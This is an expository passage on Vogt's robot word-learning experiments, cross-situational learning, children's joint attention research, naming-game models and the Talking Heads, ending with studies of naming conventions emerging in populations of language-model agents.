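The average success rates are not directly comparable, because the slow early games make up a larger part of a shorter run. A fairer comparison is between the rates at the end of 10,000 games, which were a little over 50% with the basic settings and about 75% with the tuned ones. In the 2001 paper, Vogt describes the final rate in the experiment with an invention probability of 0.1 as slightly below 80%.

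If the final rate was 75% and the ceiling was 79.5%, the hearer chose the right lamp about 94% of the time when it had detected the speaker's topic. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened because the hearer had not detected the topic, and better words could not have prevented them. In his 2002 paper, Vogt wrote that the robots could name a few objects "with a remarkable degree of success". That seems fair, given that they began with no words or categories, but they had only four lamps to name.

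The faster updates and extra invention seem to have made up for the ambiguity that came with adopting words after a mismatch, since specificity was higher than in the basic experiment. Vogt did not remove the changes one by one from the tuned version, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Raising the probability of invention from 0.1 to 0.4 made almost no difference to success, but the robots ended up with twice as many words. The number of words stopped growing after about 3,500 games at 0.1, but was still growing at the end at 0.4. Vogt reports that at the lower setting, the robots used at most seven of their 16 words frequently. On average, each lamp had two common names.

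The robots needed about 1,000 games to reach a high level of success. Vogt compares this with an experiment by Aude Billard and Gillian Hayes, in which a student robot learned words from a teacher robot. After only about 70 examples, the student used the words correctly about 71% of the time. Most of its errors also arose because the two robots were sensing different things. Vogt attributes the difference in speed to the teacher's ready-made vocabulary. His own robots both started from nothing, so they created many conflicting words and meanings that they then had to sort out.

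### Many meanings for one word

In the tuned experiment, the robots' 16 words covered the roughly 500 categories that they used successfully, which makes about 31 categories per word.

The clearest example is the word "tyfo". In the run Vogt analysed most closely, one robot kept using two categories, M-70 and M-24, for the lamp L1, but it called the lamp "tyfo" whichever category it used. When the robots successfully communicated about L1, they almost always used this word, and after about 4,000 games they hardly ever used it successfully for any other lamp.

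Lamp L2 also had two main categories, M-72 for views where only its own sensor registered much light and M-49 for views where some light also reached the highest sensor. But the robots had two words for the lamp, "luvu" and "kate", and both were still in use after 10,000 games.

Vogt suggested that lateral inhibition might have kept the competition going. If the robot succeeds with "kate" for M-49, it lowers the scores of "luvu" for M-49 and of "kate" for M-72. This makes "kate" stronger for M-49 but gives "luvu" an advantage for M-72. If "luvu" later succeeds with M-49, the advantage can shift again. He offered this only as a possible explanation, because many other things were changing at the same time.

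The competition between "kate" and "luvu" did little harm, because both words referred almost exclusively to L2 and a hearer that knew them could understand either one. The lead kept switching between them. Around game 7,000, the robots had no success with "kate", but by the end of the run it was gaining on "luvu" again. Polysemy is more damaging, because a hearer may see both lamps that a word could refer to. "Sema", one of the frequent words in this run, never settled on a single lamp and kept causing confusion.

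## What pointing, feedback and repeated exposure each contribute

In the guessing game, the robots found out after each attempt whether they had chosen the same lamp. Vogt notes in his book that many psychologists think children get hardly any feedback like this, while others say that parents do respond when a child keeps making the same kind of mistake. A child may also get help before hearing the word, through joint attention. Vogt replayed the same recordings under four sets of rules to find out how much each kind of help contributes.

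### Four games on the same data

Besides the guessing game and the observational game, Vogt used an *ostensive game*, in which the hearer knows the topic beforehand and both robots get feedback. In the fourth game, the hearer doesn't know the topic beforehand and neither robot gets feedback, so the hearer has only the word and whatever it has detected. Vogt originally called this the selfish game, but he renamed it the XSL game in the book edition after learning that its method was already known as *cross-situational learning*. This means learning a word by tracking which meanings recur when it is heard.

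In all four games, Vogt used the settings of the basic experiment, including the low probability of inventing a word.

| Game | Joint attention | Feedback | Communicative success | Actual success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSL | No | No | 0.818 | 0.241 | 0.81 |
| Guessing | No | Yes | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.82 |
| Observational | Yes | No | 0.847 | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| Ostensive | Yes | Yes | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.65 |

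Joint attention nearly doubled actual success, to about two thirds, against a maximum of about 80%. Feedback made a considerable difference without joint attention but almost none with it, because a hearer that already knows the topic learns nothing new from being told which lamp was right.

Without pointing or feedback, the robots failed. Vogt compares their success with a chance rate of 29%, but 23.5% is a better baseline, and against it they did roughly as well as guessing.

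The software nevertheless counted 82% of the games without feedback as successes. It recorded a success whenever the speaker had a word and the hearer had an entry for that word that fitted something in view, without checking whether they had chosen the same lamp. The 82% figure therefore measures how often the hearer could find some interpretation, right or wrong.

The specificity of 0.81 is more surprising, since it is almost as high as in the guessing game. Each robot used most of its words for one lamp, but the two robots must often have used the same word for different lamps. This could easily happen because an early guess gets a higher score once the robot has used it. The robot is then more likely to use that pairing again, and it never gets evidence against it.

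The robots also overestimated their success in the observational game, counting 85% of games as successes when only 67% were. Vogt attributes the difference to topics that the hearer had not detected. The figures support this explanation, since 79.5% of 84.7% is about 67%.

### The robots could not point

Vogt had hoped that the robots would establish joint attention by themselves. *The evolution of a lexicon and meaning in robotic agents through self-organization* (Vogt, 1998) describes experiments in which pointing both indicated the topic and gave feedback, but he later reported in his book that physical pointing gave unsatisfactory results. He also tried to estimate the topic from the angle at which the speaker had seen it, and with cross-correlation, a statistical technique, but both methods were too noisy to work well.

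For the four games, Vogt therefore simulated joint attention and feedback. The software compared the features of the speaker's topic with those of the hearer's segments and found the segment with a value of 1 for the same sensor. In the observational and ostensive games, it gave the hearer this segment as the topic. In the guessing and ostensive games, it used the same comparison to determine whether the robots had succeeded. Vogt wrote in 2006 that robots cannot observe each other's internal representations unless the experimenter "cheats", and gave his own work as an example.

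The hearer learned which lamp the speaker meant, but not the speaker's category for it, so the robots still had to develop their own categories and words. In the simulations by Mike Oliphant that inspired the observational game, by contrast, the hearer had access to the meaning as well as the word.

The results overstate how well pointing would work for real robots. If a robot sometimes pointed at the wrong lamp, the hearer in an observational game would learn some wrong pairings. If the feedback were unreliable, the robots in a guessing game would sometimes lower the scores of correct pairings. Vogt also thought it implausible that both robots always receive the same feedback. He suggested giving the robots a task, so that they could tell from its outcome whether they had understood each other.

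### Why ambiguous words survive joint attention

Specificity was lower in both games with joint attention. Vogt explains why with an example of two lamps, R1 and R2, and two words, F1 and F2. One robot has used F1 only for R1, but F2 for both lamps. Its highest score, 0.8, is for F2 with R1. Ideally, F1 would become the word for R1 and F2 the word for R2.

Suppose the other robot says F2 and means R2. In a guessing game, the first robot chooses R1, because it has its highest score for F2 with R1. The game fails, and the robot lowers that score. In an observational game, it already knows that the topic is R2, so it uses its weaker pairing of F2 with R2, and the game succeeds. It raises the score of that pairing and, through lateral inhibition, lowers the score of F2 with R1. So far, the scores have moved in the right direction in both games.

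The two games differ when the first robot becomes the speaker and has to name R1. F2 still has the highest score for R1, so the robot says F2. In a guessing game, the other robot may well interpret F2 as R2, and the game then fails, which lowers the score of F2 with R1 again. In an observational game, both robots already have R1 as the topic, so the game succeeds if the hearer has any entry linking F2 with R1, however weak. The speaker then raises the score of F2 with R1 and lowers the scores of F2 with R2 and F1 with R1, so it loses the progress it made as a hearer.

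Joint attention therefore removes most of the penalty for using an ambiguous word. In Vogt's observational experiment, the robots used one very common word almost equally often for all four lamps. Specificity also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so some pairs of robots ended up with much clearer vocabularies than others.

Success rates are hard to compare across the games because the hearer in the guessing game can find the right lamp only by interpreting the word, while the hearer in the observational game already knows the lamp and needs only some entry that connects the word to it. The robots that scored 0.667 therefore did not necessarily understand each other's words better than the robots that scored 0.351. A fairer test would be to have robots learn words with joint attention and then use those words in guessing games.

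The ambiguity was largely avoidable. When Vogt raised the probability of inventing a word from 0.02 to 0.4 in the observational game, specificity rose from 0.69 to 0.927, and the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.002. Actual success hardly changed, at 0.657. As in the guessing game, the robots that invented more words gave new categories their own words before linking them to a word that already referred to another lamp. The gain was much larger in the observational game, probably because failed guessing games already eliminated some of the ambiguous words.

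Vogt also ran a tuned version of the observational game for 10,000 games. Actual success averaged 0.698, compared with about 0.63 in the tuned guessing game, and specificity was 0.946. Some ambiguity remained. In one run, the robots used "keni" as the main word for L3, but they also had two common words for L2, "keni" and "xihu", which they used about equally often. Both words worked whenever the hearer knew the topic, so the game did little to make the robots settle on one.

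### How repeated exposure can narrow down a meaning

The failure of the XSL game is puzzling because there is a good mathematical argument that a learner should need neither joint attention nor feedback. A child who hears "ball" in a room with a ball, a dog and a cup cannot tell which one the word means. If the child later hears it in a garden with a ball, a tree and a bird, the ball is the only object present both times.

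Suppose there are M possible meanings, of which one is right and M − 1 are wrong. Each time the learner hears the word, the right meaning is present, along with C of the wrong ones chosen at random. The learner rules out any meaning that is ever absent. A particular wrong meaning is present at one hearing with probability C/(M − 1), and at all of n independent hearings with probability (C/(M − 1))ⁿ. Since there are M − 1 wrong meanings, the number expected to survive is

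(M − 1) × (C/(M − 1))ⁿ

If a word has 25 possible wrong meanings and 5 of them are present each time it is heard, 5 remain after the first hearing. On average, 1 remains after the second and 0.2 after the third.

An expected 0.2 survivors is not quite the same as an 80% chance of having learned the word, because sometimes more than one wrong meaning survives. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-situational learning*, derived the exact probability that none does. Vogt was one of the authors. Their formula gives 81% for this example after three hearings and 99% after five. They use the simpler expression as an approximation when the probability of success is high, so the two treatments agree. (They also use M for the number of wrong meanings alone when they discuss a single word, so their formulas look slightly different.)

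The formula also shows how joint attention could help even when it does not single out one meaning. If joint attention reduces the number of wrong meanings present from 5 to 1, the expected number of wrong meanings not yet ruled out after two hearings is 0.04. Without it, the learner would need four hearings to reach the same number.

Smith and colleagues then calculated how long it would take to learn a whole vocabulary. With 50 words, and about half of all the possible meanings present at each hearing, their formula gives about 1,200 hearings for a 99% chance of learning every word, or an average of 24 per word. For much larger vocabularies, the number of hearings grows roughly as 2M ln M, where M is the number of words. This is only a little faster than the vocabulary grows.

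Blythe (2014) cites an estimate that children learn around 60,000 words by the age of 18. By this formula, learning them would take about 1.3 million hearings, or 200 a day. This seems achievable, but the calculation assumes, among other things, that all words are equally common. In real languages, a few words occur very often and most are rare (a Zipfian distribution), so a learner may wait a long time to hear a rare word often enough. Vogt examined this problem in *Exploring the Robustness of Cross-Situational Learning Under Zipfian Distributions* (2012). He later wrote in the preface to his book that cross-situational learning is much less powerful under such a distribution, and that learning a human-sized vocabulary takes additional cues such as joint attention or corrective feedback.

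There is some evidence that people learn this way. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, found that infants could learn which words went with which objects by combining evidence from several ambiguous scenes. In the same preface, Vogt says he has become convinced that cross-situational learning is the basic mechanism by which people learn what words mean. He had come to see joint attention and feedback as aids to it.

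### Why it failed on the robots

The derivation assumes that the right meaning is always present. In Vogt's arena, the hearer detected the speaker's topic only about 80% of the time, so the probability of detecting it at three hearings in a row was 0.8³, or 51%. A learner that ruled out any meaning absent from even one of those hearings would therefore reject the right one about half the time. With more hearings, it would do so more often. In the example with 25 wrong meanings, it took five hearings to be 99% sure of eliminating all of them, but the right meaning would remain after all five only 33% of the time.

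A learner could avoid this by counting how often each meaning is present instead of ruling meanings out. In the same example, the right meaning would be present in 80% of hearings and each wrong one in only 20%, so the difference would soon become obvious.

But counting would not have helped much in an arena with only four lamps, because the robots could usually see most of them. They detected about 3.4 segments per situation, so the wrong lamps were in view nearly as often as the right one. Smith and colleagues found that learning becomes very slow as the number of wrong meanings present approaches the total, and impossible when all of them are always present. Vogt's arena was close to this limit, so it was a bad place to learn words from repeated exposure alone, even though the lamps were easy to tell apart.

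In the mathematical model, the learner recognises a meaning every time, but the robots had another difficulty here. A robot might categorise the lamp L1 as M-70 from one position and as M-24 from another, so even if L1 was present every time the robot heard a word, neither category would occur every time.

These problems explain why the XSL game failed in this arena, but Vogt and Hans Coumans later got the same game to work in simulation. Blythe argues that a learner could judge which meanings are plausible from weak and unreliable clues by combining them over many hearings. A robot that treated pointing as a hint might therefore have learned something from Vogt's early attempts at joint attention, even though they gave less reliable information than the comparison of features that replaced them.

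### Joint attention and children's vocabularies

The robot results suggest that joint attention should help children learn words, and the evidence seemed to support this when Vogt wrote his dissertation. He cites studies from the 1980s in which Tomasello and colleagues found that children who had spent more time in joint attention with their mothers later had larger vocabularies.

Many later studies have found a similar association. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language* (2022) describes it as well established, and cites a meta-analysis in which following another person's attention was more closely related to language than directing it. Some of the studies it reviews suggest that how long the infant keeps looking at the object may be the important part. *Joint attention and exogenous attention allocation during mother-infant interaction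 at 12 months* (Capelli, Grumi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 46 children, found an association with the share of predicates in children's vocabularies at 24 months.

Vogt wanted data to compare with his models, and eventually collected his own. In *Anchoring social symbol grounding in children's interactions* (2013), he and J. Douglas Mastin describe filming 12 infants in the Netherlands, 14 in rural Mozambique and 14 in urban Mozambique. They filmed the infants at home at about 13, 17 and 25 months. The researchers planned to build a simulation in which agents learned words cross-situationally, with gestures and joint attention reducing the number of possible meanings. If the model was right, a simulated infant with the same kinds of interactions as a real one should develop a similar vocabulary.

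In *Infant engagement and early vocabulary development*, Mastin and Vogt (2016) reported conflicting results from urban and rural Mozambique. They coded about half an hour of film per infant at each age and asked caregivers which of 108 words the child could say. They focused especially on *coordinated joint attention*, in which infant and partner engage with the same object, are aware of each other's attention and pursue a common goal. In the city, infants who spent more time in coordinated joint attention at 13 months had larger vocabularies at 25 months, with a correlation of 0.66. In the countryside, infants who spent more time in it had smaller vocabularies at 18 months, with a correlation of −0.54.

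At 13 months, the median rural infant spent 17% of the time in coordinated joint attention, slightly more than the median urban infant's 14%. Mastin and Vogt think the difference between the groups lies instead in what adults and siblings said during these episodes. Only 33% of the gestures people made to rural infants came with speech, compared with nearly 60% in the city, and people rarely named objects for the rural infants. Vogt's robots, by contrast, established joint attention only to exchange a word.

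Silence alone would explain why joint attention failed to help, but not why infants who had more of it knew fewer words. For that, joint attention would have to take time away from something more useful, perhaps direct interaction with another person that does not involve an object, such as talking or playing a clapping game. Infants who had more of this interaction at 13 months had larger vocabularies at 25 months, both in the countryside (a correlation of 0.72) and in the city (0.60). Mastin and Vogt also suggest that the partner matters. In a related analysis, Mastin found that rural infants who spent more time in joint attention with people other than their caregivers had smaller vocabularies, while some kinds of joint attention with their mothers were associated with larger ones.

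Other results from the project also point to differences in what the infants heard. *Rural and urban differences in language socialization and early vocabulary development* (Vogt and Mastin, 2013) found that urban infants received more than three times as much speech as rural infants, and more than three times as many gestures accompanied by speech. These amounts predicted later vocabulary in the city but not in the countryside. *Communicative intentions of child-directed speech in three different learning environments* (Vogt, Mastin and Schots, 2015) compared both places with the Netherlands. A larger share of what Dutch infants heard was meant to teach them about the world, for example by naming or counting things, while Mozambican infants heard more instructions, especially in the countryside. An instruction such as "bring it here" can accompany joint attention without naming the object.

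In a conference poster, *Analyzing multimodal gesture usage and infants' vocabulary development in natural environments*, Vogt and Mastin report that the Mozambican infants and the people around them rarely used pointing or eye gaze to redirect each other's attention. The observational game, in which the hearer always knows the topic before it hears the word, is therefore a poor model of these infants' daily interactions.

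The correlations need caution because the study had only 14 infants in each place. Mastin and Vogt reported 96 correlations between kinds of engagement and vocabulary, and ten were statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance. The negative correlation in the countryside was only just significant. The positive correlation in the city depends on vocabulary reports at 25 months, which the researchers suspect were too high. The findings for direct interaction are stronger, but they are also correlations, and talkative infants may attract more conversation.

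Other research has not settled whether joint attention works the same way everywhere. *Communicative Functions in Children Raised in Three Different Social Contexts in Colombia* (2021) found no significant difference in joint attention between children from different socioeconomic groups, although other communication skills differed. This fits the Mozambican finding that infants can have similar amounts of joint attention but learn different numbers of words.

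Researchers also disagree about what counts as joint attention. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing joint attention*, give this as one reason its relation to language remains unclear after decades of research. In Mozambique, when Mastin and Vogt combined coordinated joint attention with two looser kinds, as an earlier study had done, the correlation in the city fell from 0.66 to 0.46 and was no longer significant.

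## From two agents to a population

When one of Vogt's two robots invented a word, the other was there to hear it. In a larger population, most agents miss each invention, so an agent that needs a word will often make one up even when others already have one. The population can therefore have many words for the same thing before one becomes dominant.

### How one word wins

In *The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels (2015) follows this process in a simulation of ten agents that describe simple shapes to one another. Within 13 games, three of them had each invented a word for "dark": agent 4 "notabefe", agent 2 "vivevobo" and agent 7 "faluleru". "Vivevobo" did not spread, because its first hearer found no category for the shape and did not adopt the word. Agent 4 heard "faluleru" from agent 7 and so had two words for the same meaning. It switched to "faluleru", which it had already understood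 once, while other agents were still spreading "notabefe". By chance, "faluleru" came up slightly more often. Each success raised its score and, through lateral inhibition, lowered the competing word's. After 2,000 games, "faluleru" had displaced both other words.

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied how the cost of settling on one word grows with the population. Their model, known as the *minimal naming game*, has a single object to name and no scores. Each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at first. In every game, the model picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and they follow three rules:

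- The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the hearer does not have the word, it adds it to its list.
- If the hearer has the word, both agents delete all their other words.

An agent invents a word only if it is the speaker in its first game, because an agent that starts as the hearer learns the speaker's word. Each agent is equally likely to start in either role, so a population of N agents invents N/2 words on average, or about 500 names for one object among a thousand agents.

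These words then spread. The total number in memory keeps rising until successful games remove words as fast as failed games add them. Suppose each agent has k words on average at this point. With N/2 words in circulation, the hearer knows the speaker's word with a probability of about k/(N/2), or 2k/N. A failed game adds one word, while a successful game removes about 2k, because both agents clear their lists. Most games still fail, so gains and losses balance when

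(2k/N) × 2k ≈ 1, which gives k ≈ √N / 2

With 1,000 agents, each would have about 16 words in memory at the peak, and with 100,000, about 158. The calculation treats all words as equally widespread, which they are not, but Baronchelli and colleagues found the same rate of growth in simulations.

The number of games needed for everyone to agree grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. A population 100 times larger needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. Success stays low for much of this time and then rises quickly. In larger populations, this rise takes up a smaller share of the whole process.

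The agents are certain to agree eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. After those 2(N − 1) games, every agent has only that word. This sequence is extremely unlikely in a large population, so we cannot conclude from it that agreement will come soon.

The memory and number of games that agents need to reach agreement also depend on who talks to whom. Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, explains that if agents talk only to a fixed set of neighbours, the memory each one needs stops growing with the population. But if the agents stand in a line, the number of games needed for agreement grows as N³, where N is the number of agents, because words spread slowly from one end to the other. Networks with only a few steps between any two agents need as little memory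 as a line, and their convergence time grows as about N^1.4.

The minimal naming game leaves out most of the difficulties Vogt's robots faced. After a failure, the speaker points to the object, and the hearer always attaches the word to it. No two agents invent the same word for different objects, so a word cannot become ambiguous. Without these difficulties, competing words for the same object delay agreement in a population but do not prevent it.

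### The Talking Heads

Steels and his colleagues had already tried a similar process with cameras. The Talking Heads experiment opened to the public in June 1999 as part of an exhibition in Antwerp, with further sites in Brussels and Paris. At each site, two motorised pan-and-tilt cameras were aimed at a whiteboard covered with coloured geometric shapes.

Agents far outnumbered cameras. Each agent was a piece of software with its own categories and words. It travelled over the internet to a site, took control of a camera, played some games with another agent there, and moved on. This let Steels study a large population without building a robot for each member. Two agents could play only when they were at the same site and looking at the same board.

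The agents played a guessing game in which the hearer pointed to its guess by turning its camera towards a shape. If the guess was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape. The agents began without words or categories. They made categories by halving the range of a feature, such as horizontal position or brightness, and halved those parts again when they needed finer distinctions.

Members of the public could create agents, send them to different sites and teach them words. By the end of the first run, the population had grown to just under 2,000 agents, which had played 400,000 games. The success rate was generally between 70% and 80% over the first 200,000 games. The agents had accumulated 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but the core vocabulary was only about 100 words, and eight of these made up about 80% of use. "Wogglesplat" meant left, "gorewa" meant top and "kazozo" meant green.

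Another of the eight was "rouge", for red. At one point the agents were using "green" for red, and Steels began teaching his own agents "rouge" instead. People therefore shaped part of the final vocabulary, but the agents still had to work out what a taught word meant, and they did not always keep the intended meaning. The French word "droite" (right) also came to mean "high up", probably because some shapes were both high up and on the right.

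The first few days were an accidental test of feedback. The vocabulary in Paris was deteriorating, and Steels and his colleague Frédéric Kaplan discovered that the software for detecting which shape the hearer had pointed to was not working at all. Once they fixed it, the agents quickly built a successful vocabulary. This suggests that feedback helped, but they corrected other faults at the same time and had also improved the lighting and simplified the scenes.

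A success rate of 70% to 80% does not measure how far the agents agreed on meanings. In one of Steels's simulations, seven of ten agents used "texiraxi" mainly for tall shapes and the other three used it mainly for shapes with a large area. A tall shape often has a large area too, so the hearer could point to the right shape while interpreting the word differently from the speaker, and nothing then prompted either agent to change its interpretation. In the public experiment, "bozopite" could mean either "wide" or "large" until new scenes distinguished the two meanings, after which "large" became dominant.

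Steels regretted that keeping the experiment running had left too few people to collect and analyse the data properly. The results show that a vocabulary can survive a constant flow of new agents, technical failures and human interference, but they are less useful for measuring what each part of the design contributed.

Vogt found similar success rates in the Talking Heads experiment and his own. He attributed the limited success of the Talking Heads mainly to the arrival of new agents, whereas his own robots often failed because one had not detected the other's topic. With two agents, the Talking Heads could reach high success after about 25 games, while his robots needed at least 1,000.

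Steels's team had calibrated the cameras to the whiteboard, which made pointing fairly reliable and helped both agents look at the same area. The cameras also stayed in place, so a shape looked much the same from one game to the next, unlike the lamps in Vogt's arena.

The agents were also learning different kinds of words. Many of the Talking Heads' words described a shape's position or colour, so "left" could apply to a square in one game and a circle in the next. Vogt wanted each word to refer to one lamp wherever the robot stood. The similar success rates therefore support the general method of inventing, selecting and adjusting words, but they measure different abilities.

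### Many agents without pointing or feedback

The hearers in both experiments learned whether their guesses were right. In *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, Vogt and Coumans (2003) tested whether a population could develop a lexicon without this information. They simulated the observational game, the guessing game and the cross-situational learning (XSL) game with populations of 2, 6, 10, 16 and 20 agents.

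All agents had the same 100 ready-made meanings, represented by numbers, and there were no lamps or sensors. In the guessing and XSL games, both agents had the same five meanings in their context, so the topic was always in the hearer's context. After a failed guessing game, the hearer learned the right meaning. These conditions are much easier than those Vogt's robots faced, but they isolate the problem of sharing words.

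With ten agents, the observational and guessing games reached 100% success after about 10,000 games. The XSL game had still not reached 100% after 50,000. The games differed more in *coherence*, the average rate at which agents would choose the same word for a meaning. It rose to 1.00 in the first two games but levelled off at about 0.05 in the XSL game. The agents in the XSL game were using about 350 words for the 100 meanings, and had learned to understand one another's words without adopting them.

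The XSL game also performed worst with larger populations. Success fell from 98.5% with two agents to 62.7% with twenty, and coherence fell from 0.83 to 0.02. The other two games still reached 100% success with twenty agents, and their coherence was about 0.90 and apparently still rising.

Some of the fall in success may reflect a lack of practice. Every simulation lasted 50,000 games, so each agent took part in all of them when there were two agents, but in only about 5,000, or about 50 per meaning, when there were twenty. More practice would probably not have raised coherence, though, because coherence settled at its low level early in the runs.

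The scoring rule helps explain why. In the XSL game, the score of word w with meaning m is

σ = U(w and m) / U(w)

When an agent hears w, the upper count rises by 1 for every meaning in the context, and the lower count rises by 5, the size of the context. If the right meaning is present every time, its score is 1/5, or 0.2. A wrong meaning is present by chance only about 4% of the time, so its score is about 0.008, and the agent can easily tell which meaning is right.

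But if other agents use both "bako" and "timu" for that meaning, each word can have a score of 0.2, and hearing one does not lower the other's score. In the guessing game, success with "bako" would weaken "timu" through lateral inhibition. In the XSL game, the hearer is not told which of the five meanings was the topic, so it has no basis for choosing which pairings to weaken.

The rule also makes agents stick to their own inventions. Speaking a word raises both counts by 1, so an invented word starts with a score of 1. Hearing others use it for the same meaning lowers the score towards 0.2, but the score always stays above 0.2. A word the agent has only heard scores at most 0.2. The inventor will therefore keep using its own word, even if everyone else prefers another. As the population grows, there are more inventors, and agents hear each rival word less often.

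Vogt and Coumans then divided the population into adults, who only spoke, and learners, who only listened. After 10,000 games, the learners became adults, and new learners who knew no words took their place. In a population of ten, coherence in the XSL game rose to about 0.85 after ten generations. Adults kept using the same words, so the learners heard a more consistent language. If one word was slightly more common, more learners adopted it, and the next generation heard it even more often.

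Even with generations, a population of twenty reached only 84.3% success, although coherence was still rising when the simulation ended. The simulation was also unrealistic because adults never talked to each other. Vogt and Coumans concluded that cross-situational learning could work for learning an existing language from experienced speakers, but was an unlikely way to start one. They suggested that people might combine several strategies.

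### A hundred agents in a virtual world

For the New Ties project, Vogt and Divina built agents that combined these strategies. The agents lived in a virtual world, where they moved around, ate plants, reproduced and died. The simulations began with 100 agents, and the population later fluctuated around 110. In each run, the agents sent about 739,000 messages over slightly more than one maximum lifespan. Newborn agents had no words. Vogt and Divina switched off evolution and individual learning of behaviour to study the language by itself.

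The world contained five types of object with a total of 26 perceptual features, such as colours, shapes and distances. An agent perceived five features of each object, or six if the object was another agent. Every feature had its own ready-made category and perception was perfect, so the agents, unlike Vogt's robots, did not have to solve the categorisation problem.

Each word referred to one feature rather than a whole object, so pointing to a plant left the hearer with a small version of Quine's "gavagai" problem. Pointing narrowed the word's meaning to five or six possibilities, and the hearer had to find the right one by hearing the word again in other situations.

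Each agent kept two numbers for every pairing of word and meaning. The association score σ changed with feedback, as in the guessing game. The probability P recorded how often the agent had heard the word when the meaning was present. Vogt and Coumans had found that probabilities of this kind were slow to learn from when feedback was available, while association scores worked badly without it. The agents combined them into one strength:

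strength = σ + (1 − σ)P

Suppose a word might mean "red", with σ = 0.1 and P = 0.6, or "round", with σ = 0.3 and P = 0.2. The strengths are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 for "red" and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 for "round", so the hearer chooses "red". Repeated exposure to "red" outweighs the slightly better feedback record for "round". If σ for "round" rose to 0.9, its strength would be 0.92 and the hearer would choose it instead. The agent thus relies on feedback when the feedback record is good and on repeated exposure otherwise.

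The feedback was unreliable, however, because the hearer could not check the speaker's meaning and reported only whether it thought it had understood. When the speaker pointed to an object that did not fit the hearer's interpretation, the hearer assumed the speaker was wrong if σ was above 0.8. When the speaker did not point, the hearer assumed success if σ was above 0.8 and otherwise decided partly at random.

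The agents also had a bias towards giving new words to unnamed meanings, which psychologists call the *principle of contrast*. A new pairing started with a σ of

0.1 × (1 − the meaning's highest σ with any other word)

This is 0.1 for a meaning without a word and 0.02 for a meaning that already has a word with a score of 0.8.

Accuracy rose to about 60% in the first 2,000 of 36,500 time steps and then stayed there. Vogt and Divina counted a game as accurate only if the hearer identified the exact meaning. A hearer guessing at random would have been right one time in five or six when the speaker pointed, and as rarely as one time in 26 when the speaker did not. This is well above chance, but far below the 97% that Divina and Vogt had reached in earlier tests by giving the hearer the speaker's meaning directly.

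The vocabulary was more widely shared than this might suggest. An agent knew about 250 words on average, but the whole population used only about 50 in the last 1,000 time steps, roughly two per meaning. Most agents never met everyone else, so the words must have spread through intermediaries.

Vogt and Divina then removed one mechanism at a time:

| Removed | Effect on accuracy | Likely reason |
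|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Large fall | The hearer had to choose among the features of every object it could see |
| Cross-situational learning | Large fall | Scores could change only through rare, unreliable feedback |
| Feedback | Little change | Agents gave it in only 12% of games, and it could be wrong |
| Principle of contrast | Little change | The initial difference in scores was too small to last |

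Under the strength rule, the principle of contrast quickly lost its effect. With P = 0.6, a starting score of 0.1 gives a strength of 0.64, and a starting score of 0.02 gives 0.61. This difference will hardly influence an agent that has heard the word a few times.

Unreliable feedback added little to pointing and repeated exposure, but this result does not show how much reliable feedback would have helped. It is therefore consistent with the results of the guessing game, in which feedback was reliable.

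Hearers used pointing to identify an object and cross-situational learning, through repeated exposure, to identify one of its features. But speakers pointed in only 44% of games. In the rest, the hearer often could not see the object the speaker meant. The two agents could not stand in the same place, and the speaker did not check which way the hearer was facing, so their fields of view could be completely different.

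A hearer that already knew the word could still understand it, but one that did not would link it to the features of whatever it saw, even if none was right. The same problem had made cross-situational learning fail for Vogt's two robots, although the robots had at least recorded their surroundings from neighbouring positions.

Giving the hearer the exact meaning removes both this problem and the uncertainty about features, so the gap between 60% and 97% does not show how much each contributed. Vogt and Divina also blamed the number of agents inventing words and the movement of agents between groups with different vocabularies. They suggested that a speaker might do better if it considered what the hearer could see.

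### Language models that agree on names

The agents described so far began with no words. Recent experiments use the naming game with large language models, which have already learned a vast amount of human language. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used populations of 24 agents, all run by the same language model. In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama.

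In each game, two agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. They gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see the choices and results from its last five games. The prompt did not mention that the agents belonged to a population, and no agent received a reward for wider agreement.

The populations nevertheless settled on one letter. All the models except the oldest, Llama 2, did so by round 15, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds. In the minimal naming game, larger populations would have needed more games per agent. One likely reason for the difference is that the language models chose from a fixed list, so adding agents could not create more than ten competing letters.

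In the minimal naming game, every word has the same chance of winning, but populations of language models settled on some letters more often than others. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already tended to choose. A population could also favour one letter when its agents' first choices showed no bias, because a bias appeared after they had played some games. After one sequence of two failed games, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but when M and Q were swapped in that sequence, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this made one letter more likely to win, and repeated games amplified them.

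A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), gave agents only two words to choose from. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), interaction could strengthen or reverse the preference of individual agents, or create one where they had none. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

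Agreement is also less certain than in the minimal naming game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a critical size, which depended on the model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated larger populations with choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models. It classed word pairs that had not converged within 100,000 rounds as "mixed-state".

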